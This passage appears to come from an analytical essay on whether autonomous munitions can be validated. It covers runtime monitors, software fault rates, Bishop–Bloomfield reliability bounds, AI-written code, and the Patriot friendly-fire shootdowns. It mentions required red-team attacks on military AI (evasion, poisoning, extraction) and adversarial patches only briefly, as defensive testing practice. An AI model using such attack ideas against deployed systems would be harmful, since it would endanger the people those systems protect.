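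Proofs are more informative when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. The competition also includes networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. They have only five inputs, which describe the situation in the air, so engineers can write properties that define acceptable advice across a whole range of situations. Three tools settled all 186 of these properties. Engineers have no comparable way to describe the full range of pictures that show a tank, so they cannot write a property for a tool to prove across that range.

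### A monitor around the network

Engineers can still limit the consequences of a wrong answer. In runtime assurance, a small, hand-written monitor checks each action the network proposes and substitutes a fallback, such as continuing to circle, if the action would break a fixed limit. The monitor has an exact specification and little code, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct, as they did with the helicopter's geofence.

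For the tank-hunting munition, the monitor might permit a dive only if two independent sources place the target inside the box, the attack period hasn't ended, the object is 6 to 9 metres long, and no hospital or friendly unit on a stored list lies within 300 metres. It would then respond like this:

| What the network takes for an enemy tank | Monitor's response |
|---|---|
| An allied tank 6 kilometres north of the box | Blocks the dive because of the position |
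| A barn 20 metres long, inside the box | Blocks the dive because of the length |
| A bulldozer 8 metres long, inside the box | Permits the dive |
| A captured tank that an allied crew is driving through the box | Permits the dive |

The monitor catches errors in position, time, size or anything else that simple code can measure, but the bulldozer passes all of these checks. To stop the dive, the monitor would have to tell bulldozers from tanks, and the army needs the network because a short program can't do that.

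A second network could check the first, preferably using a different sensor, so that an enemy would have to deceive both. The gain may be smaller for errors that an enemy did not cause. A network using a thermal sensor could also mistake a bulldozer with a running engine for a target, and both networks may have been trained on data without bulldozers. As with separately written programs, nobody can assume that the two networks fail independently.

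Designers can also add a detector that measures how far a picture differs from the training data. A bulldozer on a muddy track may differ little from a tank on one, and a detector sensitive enough to flag the bulldozer would also block many correct attacks. The Department of Defense has testers support automatic alerts, shutdown and a return to earlier versions or safer modes, and wants them to detect drift in the data early. Drift is easiest to see across many pictures, so an army can detect it more easily in recordings from a whole fleet than on one munition an hour into its only flight.

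### How US testers treat learned components

Under the 2024 manual, testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, because developers who know the test pictures can tune the network to them, even unintentionally. The set must not share any examples with the training data. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and it should grow over time. Testers must examine the network as part of the complete system, and they consider whether compressing it to fit the weapon's computer has changed its behaviour.

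The manual also requires testers to attack the AI itself by trying to deceive the network (evasion), corrupt its data (poisoning), and extract information from it. The manual sets no general maximum error rate, so the performance needed depends on each weapon's own requirements.

Manuals like this one set out what testers must do, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Guidebooks, such as DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), describe how to do it. Some of the guidance is very new. In July 2025, *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) still listed the cyber-test guidebook's appendix on AI-enabled systems as due the following month.

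Required attacks on AI need people who can carry them out realistically. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told DARPA that no well-developed way existed to assess fielded battlefield AI for vulnerabilities. SABER is meant to build a red team that can do this. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), its test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team must consider effects on several sensors, and it receives different amounts of information about the systems to show how much an attacker's success depends on inside knowledge. It may also combine physical objects with ordinary hacking, which makes the tests much closer to a real attack than putting a sticker on a stop sign.

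### Whether to keep networks out of target selection

One response is to keep learned functions out of target selection until someone can validate them. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar recommendation in 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Colijn and Podar argue that states should regulate the classifying algorithm itself, because even rigorous tests can't make its behaviour in war predictable, though they don't ask for learned functions to be excluded in exactly this way.

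Hand-written targeting rules also fail. The first munition destroyed a civilian weather radar because its rule used only two numbers, and a network trained on many radar signals might have distinguished that radar from the intended target. If the network makes fewer mistakes, excluding it leads to more deaths. This is a good argument for learned targeting when someone has measured both error rates under realistic conditions. But the two-number rule is easier to check, because a reviewer can read it before the war and ask which other radars would match it. Reviewers can't work out how a network would classify a bulldozer by reading its 138 million weights, so its mistakes are more likely to be found only in use.

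How much validation is possible also depends on the task. A network that recognises one class of warship, in a stretch of sea closed to other traffic, encounters few kinds of object. Testers could collect a few thousand independent, realistic trials and support a claim of one error in 1,000, at least until the enemy starts to disguise its ships. For a network used in a town full of unfamiliar vehicles, they could hardly say what a representative trial would be. The objection is much stronger for land warfare among civilians than for the open sea. It is strongest for systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and for generative AI. The Pentagon's manual leaves both out until test procedures for them mature, but this omission doesn't forbid their use in a weapon.

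An exclusion could still let a network point out possible tanks if a person made the selection, which would make the munition semi-autonomous. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, warns that people often trust a machine's decisions too much. Still, an operator who looks at the picture would usually recognise a bulldozer, if the radio link works and there is time to look.

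## The argument from the size of the code

A few hundred lines of code can run a trained network, but the weapon around it still has to fly, navigate, communicate and arm its warhead, and that takes far more. Some writers argue from the amount of code alone that nobody can rule out accidents. Scharre puts it most briefly when he writes that in systems with millions of lines of code "some errors are inevitable". Written out in steps, the argument is:

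1. Autonomous weapons need large programs.
2. Large programs keep some faults, however carefully people write them.
3. Some of those faults can cause an unintended engagement or let an attacker in.
4. No method finds all of them before the weapon goes into use.
5. Therefore the probability of an accident stays above zero.

These steps are hard to dispute for a fighter jet, but less obvious for a small munition.

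### Two thousand faults at best

Scharre gives the software industry's average as 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and says that rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. His example of a large military program is the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines. He leaves the multiplication to the reader:

- at 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines: 20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 faults
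- at 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines: 20,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 faults
- at the industry average: 300,000 to 1 million faults

The average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines probably comes from the first edition (1993) of *Code Complete*, a programming handbook by Steve McConnell, although Scharre cites the 2004 edition. *Defects Density*, a set of lecture slides by Bugayenko, quotes the 2004 edition as giving an average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered software. The range of 15 to 50 appears in a blog post, *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), which quotes the book without naming the edition. With the newer average, the F-35 would have 20,000 to 500,000 faults.

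The low rates are better supported. The blog post and the slides both give 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines for Microsoft's released products, although the blog post dates that figure to 1992. McConnell attributes the rate of 0.1 to Cleanroom, a method in which programmers check by reasoning that their code is correct and testers then estimate its reliability statistically. He also says that projects rarely have as few as a tenth of the average number of errors.

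Military projects don't reach such rates automatically. Martyn (2021), in a post to a mailing list, quotes a House of Commons report about the software that controls the engines of Chinook helicopters. In 1993 a defence contractor, EDS-SCICON, began to review the software, found 486 anomalies in the first 18% of the code and stopped. At the same density, the whole program would have had 2,700. An anomaly may be harmless, and investigators never established that this software caused the 1994 Chinook crash covered by the report. Still, one would expect engine-control software to have the lowest rates.

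All such rates count only the errors that somebody found. A 1988 standard from the engineering association IEEE, which Bugayenko also quotes, warns that a low count can mean either a good program or a poor inspection. Definitions of an error also differ. Bugayenko counts 40 to 68 "issues" per 1,000 lines in five of his own programs, but an issue can be a user's request for a new feature. Several studies in his slides found fewer errors per line in large modules than in small ones, so faults don't grow in strict proportion to size. Multiplying one program's rate by another program's length therefore gives a rough order of magnitude at best.

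### The Space Shuttle's one error

Scharre mentions one exception. He writes that NASA drove the number of errors in the Space Shuttle's code "down to zero", but only with teams of engineers and a laborious process that would not be feasible for programs of millions of lines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) repeats the claim. Both works cite a magazine article, Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996).

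Fishman reports that the last three versions of the software, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and that the last 11 versions had 17 in total, although he calls the software "bug-free" in the same paragraph. He adds that a commercial program of the same complexity would have 5,000 errors. One error in 420,000 lines is about 0.0024 per 1,000 lines, about one-fortieth of the lowest rate Scharre gives. The true number in the newest versions may have been higher, because people had had less time to find errors in them.

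NASA didn't rely on the code being perfect. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), four computers ran identical copies of the main software and cross-checked one another every 3 to 4 milliseconds. This protects against a broken computer but not against a software fault, which all four copies share, so NASA also had a backup system, which no crew had needed up to that time. A contractor other than the developer also checked the software. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) drew on defect data from both companies.

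With the correct figure, the Shuttle is the best evidence for the rule that large programs keep some faults, rather than an exception to it. Even the effort put into its software left an error or two in each version.

The larger the program, the harder it would be for others to afford the same effort. Fishman puts the Shuttle group at 260 people. If staffing grows in proportion to the code, the F-35 would need more than 12,000, which supports Scharre's view that the process doesn't scale. A weapon with a program the size of the Shuttle's would need 260, which a rich country could pay for if it planned to build the weapon in large numbers.

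### How much code a munition needs

A fighter's code size is a poor guide to that of a loitering munition, which has no cockpit displays, no pilot to keep alive and only one weapon to manage. The estimate of 20 million lines may be too high even for the fighter. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has put the aircraft's own software at more than 8 million lines, and the larger totals include software on the ground.

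ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot, is a closer comparison. Its developers' guide puts the core code at about 700,000 lines. That total includes code a given drone doesn't use, such as code for boats, submarines and many other circuit boards. The quadcopter in DARPA's HACMS programme ran about 100,000 lines of code.

| Software | Lines of code | Faults at 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines | Faults at the Shuttle's rate |
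|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS quadcopter | 100,000 | 10 to 50 | 0.2 |
| ArduPilot core | 700,000 | 70 to 350 | 1.7 |
| F-22 | 1.7 million | 170 to 850 | 4 |
| F-35, Scharre's figure | 20 million | 2,000 to 10,000 | 48 |

A munition also needs targeting software. For the version that hunts radars, this may add little more than a library of signals and a program that compares detected signals with it. The version with a camera needs code to run its neural network. The general-purpose packages for this are very large, though engineers can strip them down for a single network. A count of lines of code also misses mistakes in the network's weights.

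If faults occur independently of each other, about 79% of programs with an average of 0.24 faults would have none (e^(−0.24) ≈ 0.79). So the premise that large programs keep some faults is practically certain for a fighter, but it could well be false for a small munition whose makers took as much care as the Shuttle group. Nobody could tell from outside whether a particular program was one of the 79%, so for small weapons the argument has to rest on the weaker premise that nobody can show the program to be free of faults. That is enough for its conclusion, because an army that can't rule out a fault can't put the probability of an accident at zero.

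A small program isn't necessarily safe. *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) lists the Therac-25 among the best-known software disasters. A single programmer wrote the software for this radiation therapy machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

### Faults that almost never show themselves

Most faults in a weapon's software could never lead to a wrong attack. A fault might misspell a word in the maintenance log or drain the battery slightly too fast. Suppose, for illustration, that each fault has a 1% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. A program with 2,000 faults would then almost certainly have at least one dangerous fault. The chance would be about 50% with 70 faults and about 10% with 10.

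Before a dangerous fault can cause a failure, the conditions that activate it also have to occur. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM examined the faults that customers had encountered in nine large IBM products and estimated how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure on one computer. About a third of the faults would take around 5,000 years. A few per cent of the faults caused most of the failures. Adams concluded that customers often gain little from installing a fix for a rare fault before it has affected them, since the fix may contain a mistake.

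If a third of the F-35's 2,000 faults each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of continuous running, those 670 faults would together cause one about every seven and a half years. A single fault that caused one every two years would produce more failures than all 670 combined. So a count of faults can't substitute for a failure rate. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, in a 1999 review of the field that Bugayenko quotes, write that equating the two is attractive in principle but "does not stand up to empirical validation".

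### From a number of faults to a failure rate

A count of faults can still yield an upper limit on the failure rate if engineers repair the faults they find. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived one in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996). They assume that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at its own constant rate, and that engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, without adding a new one. Let T be the total hours of use across all copies, and λ the rate of one fault, in failures per hour.

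- The probability that the fault hasn't shown itself after T hours, and is therefore still there, is e^(−λT).
- On average, it then contributes λ × e^(−λT) to the failure rate.
- That contribution is small if λ is large, because engineers have almost certainly removed the fault already. It is also small if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever activates.
- The contribution is greatest in between. Its derivative, (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), is zero at λ = 1/T, and there the contribution equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718.
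- N faults can therefore contribute at most N/(eT) in total.

With 2,000 faults and 100,000 hours of use, the limit is 2,000/(2.718 × 100,000), or about 0.007 failures per hour, which is one failure in roughly 136 hours. Only an unusual program would come near this limit, because all 2,000 faults would have to cause failures at the most harmful rate, once per 100,000 hours. If their rates were spread out as in Adams's data, the same formula would give about 0.0007 per hour, a tenth of the limit. Most of those failures would be harmless. If only 20 of the 2,000 faults are dangerous, the limit for wrong attacks is about 0.00007 per hour, or one in 14,000 hours.

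The formula also shows why small programs are much easier to trust. A program with 2,000 faults needs about 740 million hours of use to bring the limit down to one failure in a million hours, while a program with a single fault needs about 370,000.

Several of the assumptions fit munitions badly. A fleet of 400 fighters that each fly 250 hours a year collects 100,000 hours in one year, whereas an army would need 100,000 flights of a one-hour munition to collect as many. Engineers have to notice each failure and find its cause, which is difficult when the explosion has destroyed the munition's computer. Repairs can introduce new faults. Some faults, such as the Patriot's clock error and the F-22's date-line fault, don't cause failures at a constant rate.

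Adams's findings weaken the argument a good deal where accidents happen by chance. Their greatest weakness as an objection is that they hardly affect it where an attacker causes the accident. If failure rates were spread as in Adams's data, only about 100 of the 2,000 faults would have appeared after 100,000 hours. Fixing those would cut the failure rate by about two thirds, because they are the faults that activate most often, but some 1,900 would remain. An enemy who finds one of these in a captured copy doesn't have to wait 5,000 years for the conditions that trigger it.

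### Whether only a small core has to be right

Engineers who build safety-critical systems don't count on finding every fault. Gerard Holzmann, writing about spacecraft software, describes the standard approach as preventing faults, detecting them, containing their effects and recovering from them. He also recommends coding rules that a machine can check, because no one will read 7.5 million lines of code to find every violation.

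The best reply to the premise that no method finds every fault may be to contain the faults. If a small core of the software can prevent every wrong attack, only that core has to be free of faults, however many the rest contains. Engineers can prove programs of about 10,000 lines correct, as the seL4 kernel shows.

Suppose a munition has 700,000 lines of code, and a verified kernel isolates 630,000 of them from navigation, targeting and the warhead. Those lines handle tasks such as diagnostics, data recording and video compression. The other 70,000 could still cause a wrong attack. At 0.1 to 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines, this separation reduces the number of faults that could cause a wrong attack from 70–350 to 7–35. A verified monitor with its own source of position can then block any attack outside the box, whatever goes wrong in the 70,000 lines.

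The reply works less well inside the box, because a core that could tell a bulldozer from a tank would contain most of the targeting software and would no longer be small. So the reply defeats the argument only when a short program can detect the accident, such as an attack in the wrong place or after the permitted time, and not when the weapon misidentifies its target.

The core also needs a correct specification and working hardware. Neither depends much on the number of lines of code, so even a weapon with a perfect program would have some chance of an accident.

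### Klincewicz's argument about hacking

Klincewicz also argues from the amount of code, but he worries about intruders more than accidents. He is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's moral case for autonomous weapons, which is that soldiers commit crimes out of anger, fear or exhaustion, and machines have no such feelings. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that would break them.

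Klincewicz replies that the governor would first have to work out which facts matter. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and he explains it with a story by Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and explodes. Its engineers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions before it moves. The bomb explodes while the second robot is proving that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

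On a battlefield, a machine like the first robot would attack rashly, and machines like the other two would never decide. The governor also faces a representation problem, because it has to connect what its sensors measure with ideas such as "civilian" or "hospital". Klincewicz expects any solution to be enormously complex, probably with separate search methods for each kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in a forest. From there he argues in three steps:

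- More complex programs have more faults.
- Some faults are vulnerabilities, so a weapon complex enough to behave ethically will be especially easy to hack.
- The harm that hacked weapons could do far outweighs the harm that disobedient soldiers do, so the moral case for the weapons fails.

Unlike Scharre, he doesn't consider ordinary accidents a serious objection. He expects armies to find and remove the faults that cause them, and he thinks the few remaining accidents may be an acceptable risk.

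Klincewicz answers several objections. One is that the governor needs only simple if-then rules. He responds with Arkin's example of a drone that finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. Arkin writes that the drone has "discriminated" the convoy and then "assesses" the situation, and Klincewicz says that Arkin's use of these words hides exactly the problems that nobody has solved. Another objection is that better security could keep hackers out. Klincewicz considers this wishful thinking and points to militants in Iraq who recorded the video from American Predator drones. He accepts that a weapon without a communication link would be hard to hijack, but says that it would be useful only in stable surroundings such as a desert or the open sea, and that nobody might be responsible for the deaths it caused.

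His argument is strongest against the weapon he has in mind, a machine that replaces soldiers in a town. A munition that attacks radars in an area without civilians doesn't have to account for hospitals and taxis, so it doesn't need the enormous program.

Even for the town, the prediction about code has held up poorly. Klincewicz sets machine learning aside in an endnote, but engineers have since made most of their progress on relevance and representation with learned networks, which need little hand-written code. Given Dennett's story, a language model will usually generate the suggestion to take the bomb off the wagon. The complexity is now in the networks' weights, which don't have buffer overflows but do make a weapon vulnerable to painted patterns and poisoned training data. Klincewicz's conclusion may therefore still be right, but for a different reason than the one he gives.

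A vulnerability is also useful to an intruder only if it gives access to something important. In the HACMS tests, the attackers had full control of a Linux system with millions of lines of code and still couldn't reach the flight controls. How much an intruder can do depends on which code can affect the weapon's actions, and the total amount of code is a poor guide to that. The Predator example is weaker than it sounds for a similar reason. The militants picked up a video signal that the drones broadcast without encryption, and nobody showed that they could steer the aircraft.

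Klincewicz goes too far when he writes that autonomous weapons are more likely to be hijacked than any other military system. The F-35 has a pilot and, by Scharre's figure, 20 million lines of code. If length alone made a system easy to hack, the F-35 would be easier to hack than an autonomous munition with less code. Autonomy removes the pilot, who might notice the intrusion and refuse to fire.

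The moral conclusion still depends on the comparison of harms. In another endnote, Klincewicz says that he takes this comparison for granted and that a proper defence of it would need a quantitative assessment of the risks. His argument gives good reason to think that someone could hack a complex weapon, but he does not estimate how likely that is, or how likely the soldiers whom the weapon would replace are to commit crimes and make mistakes.

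### When AI writes the code

The published error rates are for code that people wrote, mostly decades ago. AI models now write a growing share of new code, and the US military has begun to regulate it. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, calls AI-assisted programming a "significant force multiplier" but treats the resulting code as "unverified input".

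Under the instruction, developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI generates or changes. A person must review and approve any such change to security- or safety-critical functions. The code must pass the same reviews and security tests as hand-written code, or similarly rigorous ones, and reviewers must look explicitly for vulnerabilities, logical errors and "subtle bugs". Teams must also record which models and versions they used. The instruction covers almost all of the department's software. It exempts research and prototypes until they go into acquisition or use.

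AI's most direct effect is on the size of programs. When a thousand extra lines take almost no effort to write, engineers have less reason to leave out a feature the weapon doesn't need. If AI halves the number of faults per line but programs double in length, the total number of faults stays the same.

The old rates may be too high or too low for AI-written code. Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested an early version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021 and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs it wrote for security-sensitive tasks. That result is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are much better at programming. Even a model that makes few mistakes on average may repeat the same one wherever the same problem comes up, and an enemy who finds it in one weapon could then look for it in others.

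AI may help most with finding faults before use, since models can also search code for flaws, write tests and attempt proofs. But if a model's code misinterprets a requirement, the tests it writes may contain the same error. A different model or a person would be a better check, though not a fully independent one.

The required human review could become the bottleneck. At 200 lines an hour, a plausible pace for careful reading, one reviewer would need 3,500 hours, or about two working years, to read 700,000 lines. A model can produce that much code in days. Program managers will be tempted to classify as little code as possible as safety-critical. In the invented case, the position check was missing from the navigation software, which someone in a hurry might not have considered relevant to the weapon's safety.

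None of this brings the number of faults to zero, so the argument's conclusion still holds for AI-written code. But such code makes old error rates even less reliable for estimating how many faults there are.

### How far above zero

Even if every premise is true, an army knows only that the probability of an accident on each mission is greater than zero. It could be 1 in 100, which would mean about 100 accidents in 10,000 missions, and hardly anyone would accept that. It could also be 1 in 100 million, a risk many would accept, and 10,000 missions would then almost certainly pass without an accident.

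The same premises hold for airliners and for the semi-autonomous missiles that armies already use. Airliner software almost certainly contains faults, but people fly because the accident rate is very low. An objection to autonomous weapons in particular has to show that removing the human operator, while keeping much the same code, makes accidents more frequent or more destructive.

The Bishop–Bloomfield limit is one of the few ways to get a failure rate from a number of faults. It requires a record of how long the weapon has been in use and what engineers repaired. It holds only while the conditions of use stay the same, which they won't in a war against a capable enemy.

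## Whether accidents in complex weapons are inevitable

A weapon can attack the wrong target even if its code has no faults, because parts that each work as designed can together cause an accident. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front of him and fired a dummy missile, as his instructions required. His aircraft's software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile that was better placed.

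The specification was arguably mistaken, since somebody should have switched off the substitution for tests. But a reviewer who read the substitution rule by itself would probably have approved it, because it is useful in combat and was dangerous only in combination with a test plan that ignored it.

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors gave off false signals, as they normally did. The landing software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, points out that both the legs and the software met their requirements.

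### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He named two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, so people have little chance to work out what is happening or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetable error can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected accidents to be unavoidable in systems that meet both conditions, such as nuclear power plants.

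His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

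Unlike in Leveson's examples, several parts failed at Three Mile Island, but each failure was small. The core partly melted because the failures happened together and the operators couldn't tell what was going on.

In Perrow's view, better management can't fully solve this, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite remedies. As Ding (2024) summarises in *Machine Failing*, tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps escalate quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system.

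### What an enemy adds

Everyone who works at a power plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. The enemy makes interactions more complex by using weapons, decoys and software that the designers have never seen and can't test against. Armies also automate decisions to save seconds, because the slower side may lose, and this makes coupling tighter. Jamming can cut off the people who would have supplied information the weapon lacks.

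Scharre compares this to stock trading, where rival programs also react to each other at high speed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators concluded that one program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that other programs had reacted to the sales. Researchers dispute that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators have since introduced automatic mechanisms that halt trading when prices drop too fast, but nobody can halt a war in this way.

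The twelve loitering munitions from the invented case could cause this kind of trouble. Suppose the enemy jams their navigation, and they follow their safety rule and fly home. The crew of an allied air-defence battery sees twelve small aircraft heading straight for its radar, as radar-hunting missiles would, and its rules allow it to fire in self-defence. Both rules are sensible, but together they lead the crew to fire on its own side, and it may have only a minute to notice the mistake. A similar incident happened in 2003.

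### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. To tell friends from enemies, a battery used a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.

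Two British Tornado aircraft were returning to their base in Kuwait late on 22 March, or early on the 23rd local time, when the second was lost. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry into the loss.

The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and it had worked. The transponder then failed, most likely because it lost power. The cockpit didn't necessarily display such a failure, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. They flew at the published speed and height and began their descent.

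The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent a Mode 4 signal and got no answer. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

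The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed.

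The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the word here means only that the battery was working without a full connection to headquarters. The crew decided to fire, so the Patriot wasn't acting as an autonomous weapon.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among eight contributing factors.

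### The order to make ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s.

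On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the target. With no missile to find, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

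The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites a Central Command summary that gives a different version. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre agreed. A second battery then made the same mistake, which made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The launch was deliberate in this version, whereas in Hawley's nobody meant to fire yet.

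The second battery's report may have added very little evidence. Ding writes that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the two reports had the same cause and didn't confirm each other.

Hawley's account fits Perrow's theory better than anything in the Tornado case. In Hawley's account, commanders added a safety step after an accident, and the combination of that step and automatic mode meant that an order to prepare caused the system to fire.

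### Two in eleven, or two in millions

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, considered the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and succeeded against eight and probably the ninth. They also hit two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven engagements (18%) were against their own side. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements because he includes an F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot's radar after it had locked on to his aircraft. The Patriot didn't fire in that incident, so two in eleven is the better figure for its mistakes.

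The mistakes look much rarer when measured against the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The board adds that, with some 60 batteries in the field, Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were four million such observations, the system made a fatal mistake in one of every two million.

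These rates all describe the same two accidents. The last one makes the Patriot look very reliable, but the first matters more to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the launches.

The board identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more control by operators and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

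### Which causes the safeguards could have removed

The causes fall into software, identification equipment, and procedure and training, with some overlap.

| Cause | Kind | Could validation have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Software | Yes, in tests with friendly aircraft descending towards a base |
| False track from radar interference | Software and radar | Perhaps, in trials with several radars close together |
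| In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires by itself | Software and training | Yes, in realistic trials with ordinary crews |
| Transponder fails without a warning | Identification equipment | Probably, if engineers had tried each way it could lose power |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded, communications equipment missing | Procedure | No, though an exercise might have shown what would follow |
| Return route planned without regard to the batteries | Procedure | Only in a joint exercise |
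| Crews taught to fire early and trust the system | Training | Yes, in trials that included false alarms |

Verification would have helped much less, because the known failures came from broad criteria, a confusing mode and missing information, and the code may have matched its specification throughout. Hardening would have removed none of these causes, because no intruder was involved. Encrypted IFF, itself a security measure, stops an enemy from posing as a friend, but it also makes a friend whose transponder fails look like an enemy.

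The answers in the table may also be too optimistic. Validation prevents accidents only if someone acts on the results, and tests and experts had already revealed some of these problems. In a later work quoted by Ding, Scharre writes that operational tests had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. An Army investigator who read it after the shootdowns told him that it had "predicted everything that happened".

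After the war, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) asked for more realistic tests. It wrote in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulations with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

All this makes the Tornado shootdown a weak example of an inevitable accident. Scharre accepts that the IFF failure and the operators' excessive trust were preventable. He replies that almost every accident looks preventable afterwards, and that removing these causes would leave others nobody has thought of. That may be true, but it is a claim about how often accidents happen over many years, and two shootdowns can't establish it.

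### What "inevitable" means

Simple arithmetic supports Scharre's claim that failures are inevitable over a long enough time. Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of an accident each time it is exposed to the danger, and the exposures are independent. The probability that n exposures all pass safely is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This approaches one as n grows, however small p is. If p is one in a million, a million exposures give a 63% chance of at least one accident, and three million give 95%.

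But a real weapon doesn't serve forever. If p is small enough, an accident that is inevitable in Scharre's sense will probably not happen before the army scraps the weapon.

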